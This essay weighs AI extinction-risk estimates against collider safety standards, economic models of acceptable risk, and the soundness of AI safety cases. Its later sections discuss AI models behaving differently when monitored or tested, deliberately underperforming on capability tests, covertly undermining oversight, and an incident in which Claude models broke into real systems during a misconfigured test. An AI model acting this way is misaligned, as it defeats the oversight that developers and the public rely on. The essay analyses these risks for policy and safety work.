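On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

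The AI plaintiffs have very different evidence from the plaintiffs in the collider cases. The American government told the Hawaii court that the LHC was completely safe, and the plaintiffs had to rely on a few dissenting scientists. The AI plaintiffs cite the companies' own acknowledgements that their technology might someday destroy humanity. They also cite cyberattacks and other harmful actions that AI systems have already carried out, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

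CERN's physicists had an interest in calling their collider safe, which is a reason to treat their assurances with some caution. An AI executive who says the company's product could kill everyone seems to be speaking against the company's interest, which makes the warning more credible. But the warning may also help the company by advertising how powerful its product is. It also doesn't establish how likely extinction is, or that the models now being developed would cause it.

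The German judges distinguished the LHC case from earlier cases about nuclear power. In the nuclear cases, everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill, and the question was whether engineers could contain it. In the LHC case, the government denied that there was any danger to contain. The ruling has no force in California, but the distinction helps explain what the AI plaintiffs are doing. They are trying to make their case resemble the nuclear ones by using the companies' statements to establish the danger and then arguing that the companies cannot control it.

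The companies also lack the treaty immunity that protected CERN. As of 13 November 2026, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the allegations.

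## AI extinction estimates set against the collider figures

The plaintiffs in California are relying on an intuition that many people share. Nobody would have let physicists run a collider if its own builders had thought there was a one-in-ten chance that it would kill everyone. Written out in full, this consistency argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. RHIC and the LHC could go ahead only because the chance that they would cause a catastrophe was close to zero.
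2. Activities that risk the same catastrophe should meet the same standard.
3. AI development is a like case.
4. Many of the people who know AI best put its chance of causing a catastrophe far above that standard.
5. Therefore, AI development is unacceptable while the risk remains that high.

Whether AI is a like case is a large question of its own, but the other premises can be tested without settling it.

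### The standard the colliders met

The first premise overstates what happened. Neither laboratory's reviewers named an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and the American government let RHIC start after a report whose weakest bound on the risk was about one in 10,000. Officials probably did not think they were accepting a real one-in-10,000 chance, because, according to the same report, theory ruled out the danger.

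The argument still holds after this correction, because it only requires that a 10% chance would have been too high. That is 1,000 times the loosest bound in the Brookhaven report, and it is hard to imagine anyone running RHIC at those odds. But the argument becomes less precise, because what the laboratories did doesn't show whether a chance of one in a thousand, or one in a million, would be acceptable for AI.

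### Two proposals for AI

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, gave pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman over OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk the human race would accept is closer to one in 100 million a year, which he compared with the background risk from asteroids. This figure equals the looser of the two limits that Kent considered for the asteroid test.

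Russell reached the same figure by different reasoning in a newspaper interview (Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). He argued that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

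Both steps of this derivation are questionable, though they err in opposite directions. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites the American standard for damage to a reactor's core, one in 10,000 a year, which is 1,000 times looser than Russell's starting point. But Russell then tightens the limit only ten- to a hundredfold for a disaster that would kill everyone. If a meltdown kills 1,000 people, extinction would kill about 8 million times as many, so a limit based on expected deaths would have to be 8 million times stricter. Starting from one in 10,000, that gives about 10⁻¹¹ a year, roughly a thousandth of Russell's limit. His limit allows 83 expected deaths a year in a world of 8.3 billion people, which is lenient by the standards of Kent's paper.

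Max Tegmark, who had studied collider risk with Bostrom, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that people lose control of an all-powerful AI before anyone argues about limits. He calls this probability the "Compton constant". He told The Guardian in May 2025 that it was not enough for companies to say they felt good about it. He thought that agreement on a figure among several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

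Tegmark's own estimate was a 90% probability of losing control, which might or might not lead to extinction. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people would supervise such a system. Engels and colleagues, who include Tegmark, had language models play games in which one model tried to catch another misbehaving, and used the results to model a chain of AI systems in which each supervises a stronger one. When the strongest system was much more capable than the first supervisor, supervision succeeded between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. These results do not measure the probability that a real system would escape.

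### Current estimates of the risk

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports similar figures, including 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and as much as 20% from Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

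*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of AI "doom" ranging from less than 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some people count only extinction as doom, while others include a permanent loss of human power. Sources also report different figures for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives it as about 50%.

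Surveys avoid the problem of choosing whom to quote, but they have other problems. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline specified. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly modified version of the question to the audience of an event at Harvard, whose median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so their answers are weak evidence of what informed people in general believe.

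Superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, gave a much lower figure, which Growiec and Prettner report as 0.38%. It refers to extinction by 2100 and comes from a forecasting tournament in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. More recent forecasts of lesser disasters are much higher. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. A high probability of such an event is compatible with a very low probability of extinction.

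In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question the researchers had answered. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

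The models' agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence because their training text includes the published human estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgments and may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

### How large the gap is

A 10% chance of extinction in a decade is about 1% a year, or 83 million expected deaths a year at today's population. The table compares this with the limits discussed so far. Its last column instead uses the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year when spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Limits based on expected deaths assume 8.3 billion people, except for Kent's last two figures, which are given as he rounded them.

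| Limit | Highest annual probability | How far 1% a year exceeds it | How far the superforecasters' figure exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation target, read as a limit for each individual | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 times | 50 times |
| Compton's limit, spread over ten years | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 33,000 times | 160 times |
| Russell's limit | 10⁻⁸ | 1 million times | 5,000 times |
| Kent's guess at what most people would accept, spread over ten years | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 80 million times | 400,000 times |
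| Chemical accident criterion, extended to the whole world | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 8 billion times | 40 million times |
| Radiation target, read as a limit on expected deaths (Kent) | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹³ times | 5 × 10¹⁰ times |
| The same, with future lives (Kent) | 10⁻²² | 10²⁰ times | 5 × 10¹⁷ times |

The fourth premise therefore does not depend on the highest estimates. The superforecasters' figure exceeds every limit in the table. LeCun's "less than 0.01%" is only an upper bound, but that bound, spread over a century, is 100 times Russell's limit. To conclude that AI meets Russell's limit, someone would have to be confident that the chance of extinction over a century is below one in a million.

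Comparing the AI estimates directly with the collider bounds would be misleading. A 10% chance of extinction is 5 million times the supernova bound for RHIC, but that bound is an upper limit on the risk, while the 10% is an opinion that nobody has derived from comparable data. Russell testified that he did not know where the widely quoted estimates came from. According to Axios, a 10% estimate from inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

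A risk limit has to be compared with someone's best estimate of the risk, and an uncertain estimate should not be treated as zero. British radiation officials dropped one of their limits because the estimates were unreliable. That is a good objection when the estimate is close to the limit, but an estimate of a 10% risk of AI extinction per decade could be 1,000 times too high and the risk would still be 1,000 times Russell's limit.

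### How much risk the benefits could justify

The second premise, that equal dangers deserve equal standards, ignores the potential benefits. Posner valued RHIC's research at $250 million a year. If AI could cure most diseases and make everyone rich, a risk that was absurd for a physics experiment might be worth taking. Economists have tried to work out how large a risk would be justified.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, now and in the future, and chooses between using advanced AI and never using it. Using it carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. The planner should accept any chance up to

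δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI),

where U is the total welfare people can expect if they survive, with later years counting for less. The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If it is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and on Jones's assumptions even infinite wealth would make an average American's life only a sixth better than it is today.

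Suppose risk aversion is 2 and AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. On Jones's assumptions, the future is worth 325 units without AI and 342 with it, so the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 1 − 325/342, or about 5%. If AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the future is worth 458 units and the limit rises to 29%. Jones repeated the calculation for other levels of risk aversion and for a "singularity" that brings infinite consumption immediately.

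| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the results for a risk aversion of 1 unappealing when they involve a singularity, and notes that economists usually assume a higher value. At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, no amount of wealth alone justifies a 10% chance of extinction. Longer lives do justify it, because the years gained and the years lost are in the same units.

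In a simpler version of the model, the risk continues for as long as people use AI to speed up growth. Jones tried annual risks of 1% and 2%, which he calls completely made up, although the first matches Hubinger's 10% a decade. With a risk of 1% a year and risk aversion of 2, the planner should use AI for four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction, and then stop. With a risk of 2% a year, the planner should not use AI at all, even if risk aversion is only 1.

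Discounting, which gives less weight to later years, also has a large effect. Jones's main results use an effective rate of 2% a year without AI. At that rate, the whole future counts for only about 50 times as much as the present year, so Kent's billion years of future generations hardly matter. When Jones cut the discount rate, the limit for infinite consumption fell from 7% to 3% at a risk aversion of 2. With no discounting, it would fall to zero.

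But if AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the limit to 91%. Jones concludes that people who care about the distant future might accept an enormous risk for longer lives. The figure depends on an odd feature of the model. Births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever, and the future with AI counts for about 11 times as much as the future without it. To show that this does not matter, Jones offers another example, in which the number of births each year is fixed and lifespans double. The limit in that example is 50%, which is still very high but far below 91%.

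Growiec and Prettner reach much lower limits with a similar model. They assume that AI takes over the economy and raises growth to 30% a year, unless its goals turn out to conflict with human survival, in which case everyone dies immediately. With a discount rate of 3%, their planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5 and 0.001% if it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

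The contrast with Jones comes more from how the two models value life than from risk aversion. Jones starts from what Americans will pay to avoid a small risk of death, which makes a year of life worth about six times a year's consumption. Growiec and Prettner start from a subsistence level of consumption at which life is no better than death, and their results match present consumption of about 47,000 times that level. At a risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, or roughly $2 billion if consumption is $47,000. Putting Jones's value of life into their formula gives very different limits.

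| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's limit | The same formula with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Their lowest limits come from an implausibly high value of life, so they are weak support for a collider-like standard. Their planner also gives oddly little weight to later disasters. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the AI takeover, because the discount rate is 3%.

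Some people would accept a looser limit for the sake of knowledge rather than wealth or health. In a 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. A 2% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 166 million expected deaths. The colliders also offered knowledge, but few physicists would have defended running RHIC at that level of risk.

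### Replies to the case for a looser limit

These calculations mostly compare using AI with never using it, but people could also wait until they know how to make it safer. Jones acknowledges that delay might be better while the risk can still be reduced. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause option to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the original code for this part, and said that correcting it made a pause the better choice in some cases where it had not been before.

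Delaying AI would also mean that some people die whom it might have saved. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, or 0.36% of everyone alive. Counting only people now living, and counting every death equally, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.36 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.6%. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction. The size of the benefits therefore matters less than how quickly research can reduce the risk and whether the companies and countries involved would all wait.

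The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones points out that many people think extinction is worse, as Kent did, and that allowing for this could lower the limits.

It is also unclear whose risk aversion should count. In Jones's model, poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich ones, because extra consumption would improve their lives more. Growiec and Prettner, however, expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the choice. These people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk, and they may feel that competition gives them no alternative. The models average over the whole population, so their results may be a poor guide to what these people choose.

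Defenders of the consistency argument therefore have to show that AI's benefits do not justify accepting more risk than the colliders' standard allows. They have a good case if AI mainly brings wealth, since Jones's planner rejects a 10% risk for any amount of wealth once risk aversion reaches 2. The case is harder to make if AI would greatly extend life and there is no safer way to get the same result.

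### Limits in AI policy

As of early December 2026, no AI developer, government or regulator seems to have set a numerical limit on the probability of human extinction. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to define their own criteria for deciding whether a serious risk is acceptable, and sets no maximum probability of extinction. The developers' own safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and list the precautions required at each threshold, so a company can follow its framework without stating how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

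Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and safety organizations have filled this gap themselves. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure risk, and that the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West do not support the consistency argument. They consider existential risk from AI speculative, and argue that technologists use it to justify weaker safety standards for military systems that could kill people now.

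Russell agrees with them about who should decide. He told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. His own figure, like Kent's ten deaths, is a guess at what people would accept. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. That shows the subject alarms people, but not what probability of extinction they would tolerate. Their answer would probably depend on whether the alternative to AI now was no AI at all or safer AI later.

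Even if people agreed on a risk limit, a government would still have to specify what it applied to. Kent's limits covered one machine, while the estimates for AI cover an entire industry. If 20 developers each met Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year, their combined risk could be as high as one in 5 million a year.

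## What argument failure implies for claims that AI risk is low

A developer could try to meet a limit like Russell's by publishing an argument that its model is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Readers would have to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong, as Ord and colleagues did for the collider reports.

### A very low estimate and a high one

Suppose a developer argues that its new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. A reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is. The reader's overall estimate is

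0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5%.

This is about 5,000 times the developer's figure. In a world of 8.3 billion people, it raises the expected deaths from 8,300 to about 42 million. Nearly all of the risk comes from the second term, so refining the developer's own figure to one in a billion would leave the total almost unchanged. To lower the total substantially, the developer would have to make the argument more reliable or show that the model would probably be harmless even if the argument failed.

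The 5% may be too high. It matches the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but that question was about AI in general, with no deadline. A single model that its developer replaces after six months can account for only part of that risk. Lowering the 5% to 0.01% reduces the total to about 1 in 90,000, which is still 11 times the developer's figure.

Another person's argument might put the risk at 10%, again with a 10% chance that the argument is unsound. If the risk given an unsound argument is 5%, the total is 9.5%, and if it is 20%, the total is 11%. Even the most extreme assumptions, that extinction is impossible or certain if the argument is unsound, give totals of 9% and 19%.

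Ord and colleagues point out that extremely high estimates fall for the same reason that extremely low ones rise. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9% drops to about 90% if his reasoning has a 10% chance of being wrong and the risk in that case is 5%. The chance of survival rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%.

Many estimates of AI risk are also overall judgments, not the output of one argument. Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% may already allow for the chance that he is wrong, in which case correcting it for that chance would count the same doubt twice. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that the risk is nearly zero, but raising an estimate that is already high requires evidence about AI.

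### Errors of theory, model and calculation in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have adopted the term but dropped much of its meaning. They also argue that nobody can show a system is safe enough until society has decided how safe it must be.

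Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest things to a safety case for AI. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, no developer had produced anything like a safety case for a model before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February.

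Ord and colleagues' division of an argument into theory, model and calculation also suits AI safety cases. The theory behind an AI safety case is a set of beliefs about how training shapes a model's behaviour, and it is much less settled than the physics behind the collider reports. For example, Anthropic argues that its earlier models showed no severe misalignment across many situations, and that its newer ones probably have none because it trained them in similar ways. This inference fails if a model's behaviour changes abruptly as it becomes more capable, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report.

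Modelling errors arise when a developer applies such beliefs to a particular system. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, from quietly doing poor safety research to copying itself onto outside computers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that reconstructs Anthropic's argument, calls the case that this list is complete unsatisfying, because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried its best to think of others.

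A false belief about an AI model's surroundings is also a modelling error. In 2026 Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in which it told its Claude models that they were in a simulation. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration was the best explanation and that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. Even if the company's original explanation was right, any safety argument that assumed the test environment was isolated from the internet had failed.

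Calculation errors include bugs in the software that runs the tests and mistakes in scoring the results. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use. They also mention a bug in a standard Java search routine that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

A machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies every logical step, nearly eliminates this last kind of error. But the computer takes the definitions and assumptions as given. Suppose a developer proves that a filter will block every command on a list of dangerous ones. The proof does not show that the list is complete, or that a model could do harm only by issuing commands. The model might instead persuade an employee to do something harmful.

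If the theory has a 10% chance of failing, the model 20% and the calculations 1%, the whole argument has a 28.7% chance of failing. Eliminating all calculation errors lowers that to 28%.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review of the misalignment argument relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

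Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

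The reviewers could accept the conclusion and reject much of the argument without contradiction. They thought that P(¬A), the chance that the argument against misalignment is unsound, was substantial, but that P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe in that case, was low because a misaligned model would probably not have been able to cause one. Anthropic reasons the same way about misalignment that appears only in certain situations, arguing that an attack would require a model to get so many things right that current models would probably fail.

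This reassurance doesn't last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. A safety case that relies on what models could not do in July 2026 may therefore be out of date by the following spring, although a tenfold increase in task length need not mean a tenfold increase in danger. The paper also finds that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a developer might not notice when the safety case no longer holds.

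METR has had similar reservations about Anthropic's case on a different danger, that AI will automate research and development. METR's reviewers did not think the February 2026 report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was very low (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). In November, they agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

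METR saw a great deal of confidential data for the November work. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's judgment on trust.

### When a model suspects a test

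Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from watching how a model behaves in tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs such tests on new models before release. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 spent part of 96% of episodes considering whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December 2026 findings. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

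A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested without cheating on the test. It may do so out of habit, even in ordinary use, and behave just as well when it concludes that the situation is real. But developers can no longer assume that a model behaves naturally in a test because it can't detect the test. They need separate evidence that detecting a test doesn't change its behavior.

How strongly a passed test suggests that a model is safe depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to pass it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously deceptive, and a safe model passes the test 95% of the time. If a deceptive model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is deceptive to about 0.55%. If a deceptive model would detect the test and pass as often as a safe one, the chance stays at 5%.

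In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist had this worry about the system card for Claude 4 Opus, the document in which Anthropic described its tests of that model. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but said very little of this doubt came from the card. A company that had released a deceptive model by mistake might have published much the same document.

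Test awareness can also make several lines of evidence fail at once. Suppose a developer has three tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the failures are independent, all three tests will miss it one time in a thousand. If half of each test's failures happen because the model recognizes that it is being tested, and this always defeats all three tests, the chance that all three miss it is about 5%, fifty times higher, and a fourth test of the same kind would barely reduce it.

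Many of the claims in Anthropic's argument share a weakness of this kind. The first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without being detected. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes this as the most important claim in the report. In many of the later claims, Anthropic infers that a kind of misalignment is rare because nobody has observed it, which is a good inference only if models can't hide it. Anthropic argues that its assessment holds up even when models suspect they are being tested, but it acknowledges that they may suspect this more often than it believes.

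Monitoring models in real use could provide more independent evidence, because it does not depend on fooling them about whether they are being tested. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Words or numbers

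Anthropic grades its main claims about misalignment in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Claim about the misalignment | Claim about preventing catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | expected harm is low | likely to succeed |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | very unlikely to exist | somewhat likely to succeed |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | expected harm is low | likely to succeed |

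There is a reasonable case for not putting a number on the probability that a safety case fails. Nobody can count how often safety cases fail without a large set of comparable models, including some that caused catastrophes, and no such set exists. A figure such as 3% would look far more precise than the judgment behind it, and two competent reviewers' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred.

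But verbal grades can hide how quickly doubts add up. For one group of threats, Anthropic's argument that it would prevent harm has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of these would probably happen where Anthropic is watching, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and it would probably then stop the harm. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, there is a 41% chance that all four hold, which most people would not call likely. At 95% per step, the chance rises to 81%, which most people would call likely.

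The middle row of the table raises the same problem. If "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%, as it does in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and "somewhat likely" means about 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and that Anthropic fails to contain it could be as high as 4%. For the overall risk to be low, such a model must also be unlikely to attempt a catastrophe or unable to carry one out, and readers can't see how much depends on this until they replace the verbal estimates with numbers.

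Even rough numbers are useful. Ord and colleagues expected that readers would rarely have good values to put into the formula, but thought crude ones were enough to change how people see a risk calculation. A range such as 1% to 20% for the chance that an argument is unsound reflects the uncertainty, and it still rules out a final risk of one in a million unless the model would pose almost no risk even if the argument were unsound.

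Ord and colleagues also point out that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed. A developer can state how confident it is in each claim, but someone else should estimate how likely the whole case is to be wrong. METR is well placed to do this, though it has also given its main verdicts in words rather than numbers.

### How small a risk could a layered argument support?

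The best collider argument had several layers, each of which mattered only if the previous ones failed. An equivalent argument for AI might aim to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe if it tried, that it would not try, that people would notice if it did, and that they could then stop it. If each of these four claims had a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, the risk would be one in 10,000.

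The layers are unlikely to be independent. A model capable enough to cause a catastrophe would probably also be good at avoiding detection and resisting attempts to stop it. If a model that is capable of causing a catastrophe and tries to do so has a 50% chance of escaping notice, and people then have an 80% chance of failing to stop it, the risk rises fortyfold, to 0.4%. A deceptive model might also undermine the first layer by deliberately doing badly on tests of its capabilities.

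AISI's May 2026 report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three parts of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Investigations can reveal problems while incidents are small, but they cannot protect against an extinction that comes without warning.

Even if the layers multiply to a tiny number, the argument as a whole could be unsound. The next table shows how much risk this possibility adds. The middle column uses the 5% from the first example, and the last column assumes a model whose limited capabilities keep the risk to one in a thousand even if the argument fails.

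| Chance that the whole argument is unsound | Added risk, 5% if unsound | Added risk, 0.1% if unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The bottom row uses the reliability that Ord and colleagues were willing to assume for the LHC report. METR's reviews suggest that current AI safety cases belong nearer the top. A much better case, with layers that a deceptive model could not defeat together and evidence that outsiders could check, might reach the second row. That would support a risk estimate of about one in 2,000 for a highly capable model.

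None of the figures in the table meets Russell's limit of one in 100 million, even if a developer released only one model a year. If the risk is 5% when the argument fails, the argument's chance of failing would have to be below one in 5 million to meet the limit. The developer would probably find it easier to reduce the 5%, for example by limiting what the model can do and which systems it can reach.

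## Whether colliders are a fair comparison for AI

A layered safety case for AI would be modelled on the LHC review, and a limit such as Russell's would hold AI companies to odds like those that Kent and others discussed for colliders. Both ideas assume that AI and colliders are alike. But people who cite the colliders draw opposite lessons, some treating them as a doomsday scare that came to nothing and others as a case where physicists had to address even a far-fetched danger before they could start.

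### Two lessons from one scare

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, included collider black holes and strangelets in a growing list of doomsday fears, along with rebellious robots and nanobots. He compared the fear of extinction by AI to the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that many people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. Pinker argued that false alarms do harm, citing fear of a mythical "missile gap", which helped set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi weapons, which was used to justify a war. The physicist Tony Rothman made a similar complaint about the LHC scare in Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now*.

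The philosopher Don Howard makes the most explicit argument in *Apocalyptomania* and a companion post. He describes an "apocalypse fallacy", in which the possibility of a catastrophe, however unlikely, outweighs every benefit. In the case of CERN, he thought physicists were right to do more calculations about black holes, but that a probability above zero was not enough reason to stop the project. He applies the same reasoning to AI because, he argues, every innovation carries some tiny risk of an unimagined disaster.

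The comparison is a serious one because fears about AI, like those about colliders, combine an enormous loss with a probability that nobody can check. The collider fears were backed by published mechanisms, a few qualified critics and calculations of expected deaths, yet colliders have produced no sign of a strangelet or a black hole. If governments had acted on those fears, physicists would have lost years of research, including the discovery of the Higgs boson, and probably nobody would have been safer.

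The strict lesson from the same facts is that AI companies should have at least as much to prove as the collider laboratories did. Those laboratories had to explain in public why a collider couldn't destroy the Earth, even though hardly any physicist believed it could. Many AI researchers believe that their own technology could kill everyone. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Derek Leben moves directly from the LHC to AI and asks how probable the destruction of humanity must be to outweigh an activity's benefits.

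Several advocates of strictness prefer precedents other than colliders. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls the first atomic bomb test the "one striking predecessor" of today's gamble with AI and doesn't mention colliders. He notes that the Los Alamos report on atmospheric ignition ended by asking for further work, much as OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did before the company released that model. The comparison is weaker because the Los Alamos report came after the test. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, could accept the test only because the evidence against ignition was overwhelming, and thinks a one-in-1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high.

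The philosopher Huw Price bases his argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and on airline safety. He estimates that airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights and offers this rate as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. With 8.3 billion people alive, a one in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 830 expected deaths. Price does not say whether the ceiling covers a year, a model or the whole industry. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. Airlines became safer partly by learning from crashes, but extinction risk can't be reduced that way because nobody would survive to learn from an extinction.

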